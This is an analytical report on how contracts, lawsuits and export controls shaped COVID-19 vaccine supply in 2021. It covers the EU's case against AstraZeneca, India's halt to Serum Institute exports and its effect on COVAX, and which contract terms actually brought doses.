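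A count of refusals would miss any shipments that companies gave up on without applying. These would probably have been AstraZeneca's, since Pfizer and Moderna had little reason to hold back. An EU official told Reuters that all the exports in the scheme's first two weeks were Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. AstraZeneca then applied to send doses to Australia and was refused. On 25 March von der Leyen said publicly that the company must "catch up" on its EU deliveries before exporting any more. After that, AstraZeneca would have had little reason to apply to supply a rich country, so the Commission did not need to refuse such an application to discourage the export.

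In March Italian inspectors reportedly found 29 million AstraZeneca doses at a bottling plant near Rome, and Fortune relayed a claim by the newspaper La Stampa that they were bound for Britain. The find is weak evidence that AstraZeneca was afraid to export, because Bloomberg linked the doses to a Dutch factory that had not yet received EU regulatory approval, and the company could not ship that factory's output until it did.

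So the scheme probably restrained AstraZeneca's exports but was only an idle threat to Pfizer and Moderna. How much it reduced AstraZeneca's exports is unknown. The Commission was able to estimate this, because it had required manufacturers to report their exports for the three months before the scheme began, but its press releases give totals by country, not by company.

Countries complained even when none of their shipments had been refused. The International Bar Association's *Covid-19* reports that Japan suggested the scheme had disrupted its supply of Pfizer vaccine. Japan became the largest recipient, with 267.6 million doses approved by October, but it could not know this in February, when it had to plan a vaccination campaign around licences that might not come.

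### Leiden and the lipids

*Key AstraZeneca plant gets all-clear to start shipping COVID vaccines* (Meyer, 2021) reports that by late March 2021 the EU had exported 21 million doses to Britain since the end of 2020, while Britain had exported none to anyone. More than half of British adults had received a first dose, against 11.6 per cent in the EU. The article also describes the factory at the centre of the dispute, where Halix, a subcontractor in the Dutch city of Leiden, made the active substance for AstraZeneca's vaccine. AstraZeneca intended to send much of the factory's output to Britain, but the EU wanted it. The EU's medicines regulator approved the plant on 26 March, just as the Commission acquired its new grounds for refusing exports, and the approval made it urgent to settle who would get the doses.

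The EU could have stopped these doses at the border, along with the Pfizer vaccine that Britain was importing from Belgium. But Britain could have withheld supplies too. Verfassungsblog notes that it "apparently" supplied key ingredients for the Pfizer vaccine made in the EU, namely lipids, the fatty molecules that surround the vaccine's genetic material and carry it into cells. Without them the EU would have had trouble making its most dependable vaccine when AstraZeneca was already far behind. The new regulation also covered raw materials, so if Britain had stopped exporting lipids, EU governments would have had a legal reason to stop Pfizer doses in return.

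This mutual dependence seems to have restrained the EU. At a summit on 25 March, France and some other countries were keen to use the new powers quickly against AstraZeneca's exports to Britain. The Netherlands, where Halix was, and several others were wary of repercussions that could damage the EU's own supply chain. The leaders endorsed the powers but held back from using them against Britain. A day earlier, the EU and Britain had issued a joint statement about creating a "reciprocally beneficial relationship". The EU may also have had reasons besides fear of losing ingredients. It wanted to be known as a reliable exporter, and Pfizer had recently agreed to deliver 10 million extra doses in the second quarter, which made the shortage a little less desperate.

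It is harder to say whether Britain was restrained, because it may never have wanted to cut off the lipids. It was getting millions of doses from the EU and had good reason to leave things as they were. Britain depended on those doses but still did not share any of its own AstraZeneca vaccine. Each side had enough leverage to keep existing supplies coming, but the EU did not have enough to obtain new ones without a risk that its leaders declined to take.

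The EU was similarly careful with the United States. By 11 March it had licensed about a million doses for export there, while almost no American vaccine was going abroad. The reciprocity test would soon have let it refuse more exports, but vaccine makers in the EU were short of bioreactor bags, filters and tubes, and American priority orders were making some of these shortages worse. The Commission blocked no shipments to the United States and set up a task force that met regularly with American officials to get supplies moving.

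## The AstraZeneca contract in court

The Commission also sued AstraZeneca in Brussels in April 2021, on behalf of all 27 member states, to enforce an advance purchase agreement for 300 million doses. A judge ruled in June, while deliveries were still late.

### Doses promised and delivered

AstraZeneca began working with Oxford University on its vaccine in April 2020, according to the executive who oversaw the company's Covid research (*Witness Statement of Professor Sir Mene Pangalos*, UK Covid inquiry, 2024). Britain approved the vaccine on 30 December and the EU followed in January. Under its contract with the EU, dated 27 August 2020, AstraZeneca expected to deliver the first doses in December and the last by the end of June 2021. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers* on the later settlement gives the monthly schedule, and the quarterly totals are as follows.

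| Quarter | Due under the contract | Delivered | Total shortfall by the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2020 | 30 million | none | 30 million |
| January to March 2021 | 90 million | 30 million | 90 million |
| April to June 2021 | 180 million | 69 million | 200 million |

AstraZeneca could not have delivered the December doses on time, because the EU had not yet approved the vaccine. It had less excuse for the rest of the shortfall. In late January it announced that it would deliver about 60 per cent less than planned in the first quarter, and blamed production problems at a plant in Belgium. Allen & Overy explains in JD Supra's *Best Reasonable Efforts to end a global pandemic* that AstraZeneca grew the vaccine virus in living cells, which were multiplying too slowly in the Belgian plant's tanks.

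### The EU contract

Under the European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020), AstraZeneca had to use its "best reasonable efforts" to make and deliver the doses. Clause 1.9 defines these as the efforts a company of similar size, infrastructure and resources would make, considering the urgent need to end the pandemic as well as safety and efficacy. English lawyers at Browne Jacobson noted in *EU has published a redacted version of its contract* (2021) that the phrase is often a compromise between a buyer who wants best efforts and a seller who offers reasonable ones. Late delivery alone was therefore not a breach. The Commission had to show that AstraZeneca had tried less hard than a comparable company would have.

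The definition in AstraZeneca's contract does not mention manufacturing yield, so both sides could argue over whether slow-growing cells were an excuse. Allen & Overy contrasted it with the EU's contract with CureVac, in which the equivalent definition expressly mentions the yield of the manufacturing process.

Two clauses in the European Commission's contract concern where AstraZeneca would make the vaccine. In clause 5.1, the company promised best reasonable efforts to make the first 300 million doses within the EU. In clause 5.4, it promised the same efforts to use manufacturing sites in the EU, which "for the purpose of this Section 5.4 only" included the United Kingdom. It could also use plants elsewhere to speed up supply if it gave written notice. Because of the word "only", a lawyer for AstraZeneca could argue that the first 300 million doses were supposed to come from the EU proper,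 so the company owed the EU nothing from its British plants. A lawyer for the Commission could reply that there was no reason to count British plants as EU sites unless AstraZeneca was meant to use them for EU doses.

The contract also dealt with competing customers. Clause 6.2 excused a delay by AstraZeneca if another vaccine agreement made by the Commission had caused it. The order forms that each member state signed had a similar clause for that state's own deals. Neither clause excused a delay caused by a contract with Britain. In clause 13.1(e), AstraZeneca also warranted that it had no obligation to anyone else that conflicted with the agreement or "would impede the complete fulfillment" of it.

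The Commission had given up much of its right to sue under the contract, but this part was blacked out in the version it published in January 2021. The Italian broadcaster RAI then released the full text. Hoecklin and Cullinan (2021), in *EU Cannot Sue AstraZeneca*, reported that the Commission and member states had waived claims over late delivery, except where AstraZeneca had committed wilful misconduct or broken EU regulatory requirements. Wilful misconduct would have been hard to prove. The contract's definition has three parts, including an intention "to achieve a wrongful purpose", and the Commission would have needed clear and convincing evidence of each. Two lawyers who read the full text for NL Times' *Experts* (2021) concluded that the Commission's claims would fail.

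The Commission's remaining remedies mostly involved money. It had agreed to pay €336 million in advance, and could withhold the last third if AstraZeneca didn't show progress. It could also suspend payment for late doses, or end the contract over a serious breach that AstraZeneca failed to fix. None of these remedies was much use to governments that wanted more vaccine, and ending the contract would have released AstraZeneca from supplying any.

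### The British contract

The UK government's *Supply Agreement for AZD1222* (2020) is dated 28 August 2020, one day after the EU's contract. The two contracts define best reasonable efforts almost identically. A lawyer who had compared the published versions considered their language essentially the same, according to a CNN report carried by KION.

The two contracts differ in other ways, most importantly in how they treat factories. The EU's contract lists planned manufacturing sites, while Britain's has a schedule defining a "UK Supply Chain" and a clause on rights over that supply chain and its protection. Britain's contract also builds on the licence Oxford granted AstraZeneca for its vaccine on 17 May 2020, which gave the British government certain rights and Britain priority for 100 million doses. AstraZeneca had therefore promised Britain priority three months before it assured the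 Commission that it had no conflicting obligations.

The British contract also allows fewer excuses. The EU's force majeure clause lists epidemics, shortages and embargoes among the events that excuse a party. The British clause excuses shortages of materials and failures by suppliers only if AstraZeneca has taken all reasonable steps to avoid them. It excludes the pandemic and Brexit because the parties could foresee them.

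The British contract has a clause on remedies and limiting losses, and a schedule of performance targets. The Conversation's *Did the UK outsmart the EU over AstraZeneca vaccines* described the penalties for failing to supply Britain as fierce. If AstraZeneca had to fall short on one of the two contracts, it had good reason to choose the EU's.

### Did Britain simply have the better contract?

In early 2021, many people in Britain attributed the difference in supply to the terms of Britain's contract. Those terms were stricter, but two objections limit how much of the difference they explain.

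Britain's advantage began well before either contract. The Tony Blair Institute's *EU and UK's AstraZeneca Tug of War* reports that the government committed £65 million to a British supply line in April 2020, which became a binding agreement in May. Peston, in *Is the EU to blame for AstraZeneca's vaccine shortage?*, argues that AstraZeneca therefore had three more months to fix the many problems in production for Britain. On this account, even if the EU had signed a contract identical to Britain's in August, it would still have been short of vaccine in February, because its factories would have been just as far behind.

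British plants were working well because of the head start, but AstraZeneca still chose to keep their output for Britain when the European plants were in trouble. The stricter British terms and the priority in the Oxford licence probably influenced that choice.

The other objection is that a company that has promised the same doses to two customers cannot legally excuse itself to one by pointing to a firmer promise to the other. LSE's *Has the UK really outperformed the EU on Covid-19 vaccinations* (2021) makes this point and notes that the EU signed first. The warranty in clause 13.1(e) strengthens the argument, because the more clearly Britain's contract gave it priority, the more clearly AstraZeneca had told the Commission something untrue. According to The Conversation, both sides had a case. Britain relied on a contractual right to be served first, while the EU believed that AstraZeneca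 should have cut every customer's deliveries in proportion.

So Britain had the better contract for getting vaccine, but AstraZeneca still had to answer for breaking the EU's.

### What the Commission asked for and what it got

Belgian law governed the EU's contract, which required the parties to try negotiating before they took a dispute to the Brussels courts. The Commission began negotiations on 19 March 2021, but they produced no more doses. On 26 April the Commission filed an urgent case, in which a Belgian judge can make a provisional ruling without deciding the whole dispute. According to Maier-Lohmann's *EU v. AstraZeneca* (2021), it started an ordinary case on 11 May so that the court could also examine the contract in full.

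In the urgent case, the Commission wanted 90 million doses between April and June. With the 30 million it already had, it would have received 120 million by the end of June, the number AstraZeneca had originally promised by the end of March. It also wanted the court to order delivery of the rest of the 300 million. To enforce this, its lawyer asked for penalties of €10 per dose for each day of delay and €10 million for each infraction, according to DW's *EU seeks fines for AstraZeneca over COVID vaccine delays*.

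On 18 June the judge ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses: 15 million by 26 July, 20 million by 23 August and 15 million by 27 September. It would owe €10 for each dose it had not delivered by the deadline, up to €500 million. AstraZeneca was selling the vaccine at cost, which the contract put at about €870 million for the first 300 million doses, or €2.90 each. The penalty for a late dose would therefore have been more than three times its price.

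The required number of doses was much less demanding. The judge counted everything AstraZeneca had delivered since the end of March, which was already more than 40 million doses. The company had therefore met the July and August deadlines by the day of the judgment, and it had over three months to deliver fewer than 10 million more. It did so by the end of June and never paid a penalty.

### What the judge found

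The judge criticised AstraZeneca's conduct much more harshly than her order suggests. The European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021) quotes her at length, though the Commission chose passages that favoured its own case.

The judge's main finding was that AstraZeneca committed a serious breach by not using Oxford Biomedica, a British manufacturer named in the EU's contract, to supply the EU. AstraZeneca had reserved its plant for Britain, even though the plant's yield was twice that of the Novasep, Catalent and Halix plants. Given the delays and the trouble at Novasep and Catalent, the judge thought that a normally careful drug company in the same crisis would not have deliberately denied the EU everything from its most productive plant. She found that AstraZeneca "intentionally chose not to use the means at its disposal".

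The definition of best reasonable efforts proved stronger here than many people had expected. AstraZeneca could plausibly say that any company might have had trouble growing cells in Belgium, and according to the company, the judge accepted that these difficulties had contributed substantially to the delay. It would have had a much harder time arguing that any company would have kept its best plant for another customer. An efforts clause seems to protect a buyer somewhat against a supplier that favours someone else, but only a little against bad luck in production.

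The judge also found that AstraZeneca's obligations to Britain conflicted with the EU's contract and that the company had "apparently" broken its warranty deliberately. AstraZeneca had signed the two contracts through different companies, one Swedish and one British, but she treated the companies as a single business. These findings were provisional. The court planned to hear the ordinary case in September, and they would not have bound the judge in that case.

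The lawyers who had predicted failure were wrong, probably because the Commission asked mainly for deliveries rather than compensation. The finding that AstraZeneca had acted intentionally must also have made the waiver harder to rely on.

### Why both sides claimed victory

The Commission had won on the question of fault. It announced that AstraZeneca could no longer refuse to use its British plants for EU orders. The Commission considered this more important than the 50 million doses because AstraZeneca still owed the rest of the 300 million.

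AstraZeneca had won on almost all the demands that would have burdened it. The company told Reuters that it owed only 80.2 million doses by late September and would "substantially exceed" that by the end of June (*AZ says EU loses legal bid for more supplies by end June*, Reuters via Cyprus Mail, 2021). It also said that the judge had dismissed the Commission's other requests and found that the EU had no right to be served before other customers.

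AstraZeneca and the EU also disagreed about what the ruling meant for the British plant. AstraZeneca said that the judge had rejected a request to force it to use a British site, according to Medical Xpress' *Court order on AstraZeneca falls short of EU demand* (2021). An EU lawyer told Reuters that the company would have to use the Oxford Biomedica plant if it could not otherwise meet its commitments, as Guarascio reported the same day. Both accounts are fair, because the judge treated the plant as one AstraZeneca should have used but declined to order its use in future. She had no evidence that the company would ignore her ruling. If it did, the Commission could complain at the September hearings.

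### The settlement

The hearings never took place. On 3 September 2021 the Commission and AstraZeneca agreed to end both cases, and AstraZeneca committed to delivering the remaining 200 million doses, with 60 million due by the end of September, 75 million more by the end of December and the last 65 million by the end of March 2022. The last doses would arrive nine months later than first planned. The September target was not difficult, since AstraZeneca had already released about 40 million of the 60 million doses by the end of August.

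The new terms were better for the EU in one respect. AstraZeneca replaced its best reasonable efforts with a "firm commitment", and it could supply the doses from any plant in the world that the EU's medicines regulator had approved. It would give a rebate of 10 per cent on each delayed dose after one month, 25 per cent after two and 40 per cent after three or more. To avoid the rebate, it had to prove that the delay was beyond its reasonable control, whereas under the old contract the Commission had to prove a lack of effort. The new schedule assumed that there would be no catastrophe and that the regulator would approve two more plants by the end of October.

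At the contract's estimated cost of €2.90 a dose, the largest rebate was about €1.16, compared with €10 in the judge's order. The Commission had accepted a firmer promise with a weaker penalty when it needed the doses less urgently. The share of EU adults who were fully vaccinated reached 70 per cent in the week of the settlement, according to the European Commission's *Daily News 03 / 09 / 2021* (2021).

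### How late the remedies came

The shortage was worst in the first months of 2021. By mid-February, Britain had given a first dose to more than a fifth of its people, and the EU to little more than 4 per cent at best.

| Date | Legal step | Supply at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2021 | Commission threatens to sue | AstraZeneca has just cut its first-quarter deliveries |
| 19 March | Formal negotiations begin | First quarter about to end 90 million doses short |
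| 26 April | Urgent case filed | Another 80 million doses due by the end of the month |
| 18 June | Judgment | More than 70 million doses delivered in total |
| 3 September | Settlement | 70 per cent of EU adults fully vaccinated |
| 27 September | Last deadline in the judge's order | AstraZeneca had met it by the end of June |

The court gave judgment less than eight weeks after the Commission sued, even though the two sides disputed the contract's wording. Ordinary cases can take far longer. Pfizer sued Romania in the same court in December 2023 to make it honour its share of a vaccine contract, and *Communique de presse* (2026), a press release about that case, dates from April 2026.

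Suing earlier might have saved the Commission some time, but probably not enough to get doses in the first quarter. If it had given formal notice of a dispute at the end of January, spent the 20 days that the contract allowed for arranging talks, and then sued at once, it would have had a judgment in mid-April, assuming the court took as long as it did in the actual case. Any doses the court ordered would have taken more weeks to arrive.

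The threat of a lawsuit got a faster response from AstraZeneca than the lawsuit did, though the response was only a promise. IBA Global Insight reported that within a week of the threat, the company had promised nine million more doses by 31 March, which would have brought the first-quarter total to about 40 million. It delivered 30 million. The Commission also had export licensing in force by the end of January, which gave it some control over doses that already existed.

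The judgment may have helped the Commission negotiate the settlement, and it could have mattered a lot if AstraZeneca had kept falling behind while Europe was still short of vaccine. But a Brussels judge could only give orders to AstraZeneca. If the company had tried to send doses from Oxford to the EU in the spring and the British government had stopped them, the EU's contract would probably have excused the company, because the force majeure clause covers embargoes and the acts of "any governmental authority".

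## India's vaccine export stop and COVAX

In March 2021 the Indian government told the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence, to put Indian orders ahead of foreign ones. It did not publish the instruction and denied that there was a ban. Britain and Canada lost shipments, but COVAX, which was relying on Serum for most of its early doses, lost more than any other customer.

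### Why COVAX depended on one manufacturer

COVAX began in April 2020, led jointly by the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine research funder CEPI, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries. Gavi negotiated and signed the purchase contracts. More than 190 countries joined. Richer countries paid for their own doses, and donors paid for doses for the 92 poorer countries. The organisers hoped that such a large pooled order would give COVAX influence over manufacturers, and aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

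COVAX had much less influence than its designers had hoped, because rich countries were also buying vaccines for themselves. The designers had expected this, but not on such a scale, according to *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned. The United States, Britain and the EU were already paying manufacturers while COVAX was still working out its strategy. The low prices that Gavi negotiated may also have moved COVAX further back in the queue. By the end of 2020, COVAX had only two binding contracts, for 200 million doses from Serum and 170 million from AstraZeneca.

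Serum was a sensible choice because it produced cheaply on a huge scale and had supplied Gavi for years. AstraZeneca had promised Oxford University that it would supply poorer countries, and in June 2020 it licensed Serum to make its own version of the vaccine, Covishield. Gavi ordered 100 million doses that summer and another 100 million in September, at $3 each. It paid half the price, $300 million, in advance so that Serum could expand its factories. The Gates Foundation provided the money because Gavi did not have it yet. Gavi also had an option on several times as many doses (Gavi 2020), and by March 2021 the planned total was 1.1 billion, according to BusinessWorld's *India delays exports of Astra shot*.

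The contract protected Gavi if AstraZeneca's vaccine failed, because Serum could fill the order with one developed by Novavax, an American company. But Serum was going to make both vaccines, so the second would not help if the Indian government kept doses at home. Cooper and colleagues concluded that COVAX's designers had underestimated how far countries would put their own people first.

### From March to November 2021

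Poonawalla, Serum's chief executive, warned foreign governments in February that the company had been "directed to prioritise the huge needs of India", but Serum kept exporting for a few more weeks. By the second half of March, infections were rising fast, and the cabinet decided to offer vaccination to everyone over 45 from 1 April. *India delays big exports of AstraZeneca vaccine* (Farzan, 2021) cited a person close to the matter who said the health ministry had "conveyed" to Serum that deliveries to the Indian government should come before exports. The government would take all 60 million doses that Serum made in April.

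On 2 April a foreign ministry spokesman said that India had imposed no export ban, but that vaccines were "primarily purposed for domestic consumption", The Hindu reported. Reporters asked him about Nepal, which had reportedly requested five million more doses and received no answer.

India's vaccine exports slowed before they stopped. Total shipments rose from 60.5 million doses by about 24 March to 64.5 million by 9 April, according to foreign ministry figures in BusinessWorld and in Business Insider Bangladesh's *‘No ban on exports of vaccines’*. COVAX got only about half a million of those 4 million additional doses, although Serum had pledged to put COVAX first among its foreign customers. COVAX then received nothing from Serum between the end of April and 26 November.

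Gavi (2021) announced on 25 March that Serum had supplied COVAX with 28 million doses. Gavi had expected 40 million more in March and up to 50 million in April. When exports resumed eight months later, the total was still just under 30 million, according to Al Jazeera's *India’s Serum Institute resumes vaccine exports to COVAX* (2021). About 10 million of these had probably never left India, which was one of the 64 countries that COVAX supplied from Serum.

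COVAX delivered almost a billion doses in 2021, half its target. It came closer to its target for the 92 poorer countries, delivering 833 million of 950 million doses, but most of them arrived late in the year. The delay was worst for low-income countries, which got 79 per cent of their vaccine from COVAX that year. Meanwhile India used most of Serum's output, some of it from capacity that Gavi's advance payment had helped to build.

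Poonawalla had said in April that Serum would supply only India for "the next one or two months". The American mask rule and the EU's vaccine licensing had expiry dates, and their governments had to extend them publicly. India's unpublished instruction had no expiry date, so India could keep it in force without announcing anything. Serum said it could resume exports because it had reached its target of a billion doses early, so India, like the United States, seems to have released vaccine once it had plenty.

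### Britain's missing five million

Britain had ordered 100 million doses from AstraZeneca, and 10 million of these were to come from Serum, according to London South East, a financial news site. Five million arrived in early March, but the other five million, which the government expected that month, did not. BBC's *Covid vaccine* reported that the health service in England told clinics not to offer first doses to younger age groups in April. Britain still had its own AstraZeneca plants and Pfizer doses from Belgium, so its vaccination campaign continued, though more slowly.

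The people involved gave conflicting explanations for the delay. According to ThePrint, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that it concerned Indian permission to export the doses. Oxfam wrote that Serum had asked for that permission. But Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, said that "the Indian government hasn't stopped any exports" (City A.M.'s *Covid-19 vaccine shortage*). Poonawalla said the delay had "nothing to do" with Serum, according to BloombergQuint's *India Shipment of Astra Vaccine Said to Be Behind U.K. Delay*, while his company's spokesman said further deliveries would depend partly on India's needs. Johnson may have been trying to avoid a quarrel that would make the doses even harder to get.

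Canada's doses from Serum were also on hold, for an unspecified period, according to Republic World (2021).

### India's defence

India had a good case for keeping its vaccine in spring 2021. By late March it had exported 60.5 million doses, more than 10 million of them as gifts, and given 52 million to its own people. The Indian High Commission in Colombo claimed in *Response of spokesperson of the Indian High Commission to media queries* (2021) that no other country had shared so many doses while vaccinating its own population. India had been more generous than the United States, which had only just agreed to lend 4 million doses to its neighbours. The EU had licensed about 43 million doses for export by then, and those were commercial sales.

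Some of the countries waiting for Indian vaccine had also ordered far more than they needed. Britain had ordered more than 400 million doses of various vaccines, enough for three two-dose courses per person. It had done so partly because nobody knew which vaccines would work, but purchases like these had helped make COVAX dependent on Serum.

This is a much better answer to Britain than to the low-income countries in COVAX, which had hoarded no vaccines and had few other suppliers. The wave of infections is also a much better explanation for halting exports in April than for keeping them halted until late November.

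### What the contracts allowed

Gavi's contract with Serum is secret, but the Health Justice Initiative's *Vaccine Purchase Agreement* (2023) reproduces the one that the South African health department signed with Serum in January 2021 for 1.5 million doses. The department paid the full $8 million in advance. If Serum had not delivered every dose by the end of February, it had to refund the price of the missing doses within ten business days of a written request.

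The department could expect little beyond a refund. Under an annex, delays caused by uncertain stocks were not a breach. If the contract ended for any reason, Serum could claim damages but the department could not. Indian law governed the contract, and only the courts of Pune, where Serum has its headquarters, could hear disputes. South Africa had paid about two and a half times the EU's price for essentially the same vaccine, according to Devex, a development news site. Gavi may have obtained better terms, since it was a far bigger customer and had helped pay for the factories.

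Any claim Britain had for the delay was probably against AstraZeneca, since the Serum doses were part of its AstraZeneca order. But a source told the BBC that those doses had no fixed delivery date, and AstraZeneca said its own deliveries were on schedule. Britain does not seem to have recovered anything.

NDTV's *AstraZeneca Legal Notice To Serum Institute Over Vaccine Delays* (2021) reported on 7 April that AstraZeneca, the licensor, had sent Serum a legal notice over late deliveries. Poonawalla would not discuss the notice because it was confidential. An Indian foreign ministry spokesman referred reporters' questions about it to Serum. No outcome appears to be public, so it is unclear whether AstraZeneca recovered anything.

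Gavi did not publicly pursue Serum over the delay. By the time Gavi had a steady supply, demand in poorer countries had fallen, and it had to negotiate the cancellation of orders it no longer needed. *Vaccine-makers kept $1.4 billion in prepayments for canceled COVID shots*, a New York Times article reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star, reports that Gavi cancelled 145 million Serum doses and let the company keep the advance payment for them, to cover materials it had already bought. In return, Gavi received a credit note of undisclosed size for the routine vaccines it buys from Serum every year.

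Gavi got more from Novavax than from Serum, after Novavax failed to deliver any of the doses it sold to COVAX directly. Novavax agreed to pay up to $475 million in a settlement that could be worth $700 million including vaccine credits, according to BioPharma Dive. Novavax's more complete failure gave Gavi a stronger claim, but Gavi also had good reason not to fight Serum, because it depended on the company for childhood vaccines.

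### Proving an instruction that nobody published

The force majeure clause in South Africa's contract excuses Serum for delays caused by the "action, inaction, laws or restrictions of any government", which could cover even a ministry's failure to answer an export request. The clause excludes the pandemic itself, so Serum could not rely on rising infections alone and would have had to show that the government had stopped it from delivering. Serum also had to notify the buyer promptly, supply whatever evidence it reasonably could, estimate how long the delay would last, and use its best efforts to deliver by other means.

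Force majeure covers only causes beyond a company's control, and a company that merely agrees to a government request has made a choice. India published no export ban that Serum could have shown its customers, and a customer suing Serum could have quoted the foreign ministry's statement that there was no ban. The customer could also have quoted Poonawalla, who told Das in *AstraZeneca has sent us legal notice for vaccine supply delay* that Serum was supplying only India at the government's "request" and because of "the needs of our people". In Pharmaceutical Technology, he attributed the missed deliveries to Serum's "prioritisation of Indian supplies".

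Serum could fairly have replied that it was hard to refuse a request from the government that controlled its exports. Poonawalla had said in February that the company was "directed" to put India first. Serum also had no obvious commercial reason to favour India, because foreign customers paid substantially more per dose. But NDTV reported that Poonawalla had mentioned a "first claim" deal with India. If Serum had agreed to this in a contract, its position was closer to that of AstraZeneca, which put Britain ahead of the EU.

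Without a written order, customers also had nothing to challenge in court and could not check how many doses the instruction covered or when it would end. Some vaccine was still leaving India in early April, but a customer that received none could not tell whether the government or Serum had decided who would get it.

The best evidence that export restrictions kept Serum from delivering came from the organisations it was failing to supply. UNICEF, which handled procurement and delivery for COVAX, told Reuters of a "setback in securing export licences". The minutes of Gavi's board meeting on 22 March record that Serum would be unable to deliver 90 million doses "due to export restrictions". Three days later, Gavi publicly attributed the delays to "increased demand for COVID-19 vaccines in India". Increased demand would not by itself have excused Serum under a clause like South Africa's. Gavi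 was still negotiating with the Indian government for some of those doses, and it probably thought that publicly blaming the government would make them harder to get.

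## Which pandemic contract terms and treaties held

Buyers relied on seven main kinds of contract term to get vaccines on time. The terms that mostly worked put the factory in the buyer's country, placed the buyer ahead of other customers, or gave the supplier something it wanted besides the purchase price. Delivery dates, penalties, advance payments and promises of effort achieved much less while vaccine was scarce. Treaties did very little to stop governments from withholding doses.

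| Term | Main test | Did doses arrive on time? |
|---|---|---|
| Best reasonable efforts | The Commission sued AstraZeneca in Brussels, and the judge found a breach | No. AstraZeneca was 200 million doses short by the end of June 2021 |
| Fixed delivery dates | The Brussels judge set three deadlines | Yes, but AstraZeneca had already delivered most of the doses |
| Penalties for lateness | The judge set €10 a dose, which AstraZeneca never had to pay | No sign that a penalty brought any dose forward |
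| Prepayment | COVAX paid Serum half the price in advance | No. Serum sent COVAX nothing from the end of April to late November 2021 |
| Priority over other customers | The United States and Britain had it at plants on their own soil; Serum promised COVAX first place among foreign customers | Mostly yes for the United States and Britain, no for COVAX |
| Production in the buyer's territory | Australia relied on the manufacturer CSL in 2009 and 2021 | Yes, though in 2021 many Australians needed a different vaccine |
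| Something the supplier wanted | Israel gave Pfizer health data | Yes, from December 2020 |

The successful cases combined more than one protection, so it is hard to say how much any one term contributed. The United States and Britain had priority at factories whose doses no foreign government could block them from receiving. Nobody has shown that a priority clause can get doses across a border when the exporting government wants to keep them.

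### Dates, penalties and priority

The Commission's vaccine contracts became firmer as the shortage eased. The European Court of Auditors examined all 11 that the Commission signed between August 2020 and November 2021. Most had only provisional delivery schedules, and four stated that the manufacturer was not liable for late deliveries. Five let the Commission end the contract or cancel orders if doses were late enough. Four of the more recent ones reduced the price of late doses, and two signed in 2021 gave the EU priority, with penalties, from 2022 onward. By then Europe had plenty of vaccine, so these terms have never been tested in a shortage.

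Price reductions may be too small to change a manufacturer's behaviour. Bown (2023), in *The WTO and Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience during a Pandemic*, puts the price of a course of Covid vaccine at $4 to $60 and its value to society at about $6,200. A company that forfeited the whole price would still lose far less than its customer lost from the delay. The same gap gives a company little commercial reason to build a bigger factory just to fill its orders sooner. Bown therefore favours paying for production capacity and for a set number of doses by a set date, because an order for doses alone lets the company add the buyer to a queue.

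According to the auditors, none of Britain's five contracts included penalties for late delivery, despite their reputation for severe ones. Their priority clauses were also limited. One covered only the initial order. Another gave Britain priority for doses made in Britain, but not for doses that AstraZeneca or another supplier provided from abroad to make up a shortfall.

Five of the American government's six vaccine contracts also let it place officials inside the manufacturers' plants, where they could see production problems as they developed. The Commission did not start its own task force on manufacturing until February 2021, after it had signed most of its contracts.

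A buyer without good information can't easily tell whether a late supplier has broken an efforts clause. By the end of June 2021, Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen had delivered only a third of the doses in its EU contract, the same proportion as AstraZeneca. The Commission did not sue Janssen, which had explained its difficulties and what it was doing about them.

### Israel's data

Israel's vaccination campaign was widely described as the fastest in the world. The Algemeiner's *Israeli Health Ministry Publishes Data-Sharing Contract Inked With Pfizer* (2021) dates the first shipment to 9 December 2020. By mid-January more than two million people, over 22 per cent of the population, had received a first dose.

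On 6 January 2021, Israel's health ministry and Pfizer signed the *Real-World Epidemiological Evidence Collaboration Agreement* to study the results of vaccination. The ministry sent Pfizer weekly totals of cases, hospital admissions, patients on ventilators, deaths and vaccinations, some broken down by age. In return, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes, Pfizer committed to deliver fast enough for "maintaining a vaccination rate sufficient to achieving herd immunity", when enough people are immune that the virus stops spreading. In effect, Pfizer promised to supply doses as quickly as Israel could use them.

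Pfizer had its own reason to keep this promise. It wanted early evidence of how the vaccine performed across a whole country, and slower deliveries would have delayed it. Late deliveries would therefore have hurt Pfizer even if Israel never went to court. The 3M settlement had also worked because each side had something the other wanted.

The data were probably only part of the explanation. The first shipment came four weeks before the agreement, although an earlier supply contract had already committed both sides to share information. Israel also seems to have paid a high price. The Algemeiner's figures of $237.5 million for 8 million doses work out at about $30 each, while CTech's *Responding to calls for transparency, Israel publishes contract of data-sharing vaccine deal* gives a reported price of $47, double what most countries paid. Israel was also small and had health funds that could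 distribute the vaccine quickly and monitor its effects, according to IAPP's *Big data and the pursuit of herd immunity*. Both made Israel's data valuable, but they would have helped its vaccination campaign anyway.

The published text also doesn't specify how many doses Israel would get in return for its data, as the news agency AFP pointed out in Business Recorder's *Israel releases data-sharing deal with Pfizer*. Under one clause, nothing either side provides depends on how much Israel buys. That may be standard anti-bribery language, and the ministry blacked out parts of the document before publishing it.

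Few other countries could have made the same bargain, because Pfizer would have learned much less from a fifth national study than from the first. The agreement also required both sides to obey export control laws, including American and EU ones, so it offered Israel no protection against a government order blocking exports. Israel's early doses probably came from the EU, which exempted exports to Israel from its vaccine licensing rules until late March.

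### CSL and the advantage of a local factory

In the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States had to wait behind its ally Australia for vaccine from CSL, a company based in Melbourne. Australia ordered vaccine against the new H1N1 strain from CSL in May and bought 21 million doses, according to the Australian Department of Health. The US health department ordered 36 million doses from CSL, out of a total of 251 million from five manufacturers. In Good Morning America's *US slashes swine flu vaccine estimate*, an American official, Robin Robinson, said CSL had to make vaccine for Australia first because it was winter there.

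CSL then fell so far behind on the American order that the department cut it to 14 million doses at the end of the year. A spokeswoman attributed the delay largely to CSL's shifting production to Australia, according to CIDRAP News' *US reduces order for CSL's H1N1 vaccine* (2010). The department's contracts allowed the cut, and it apparently sought no damages.

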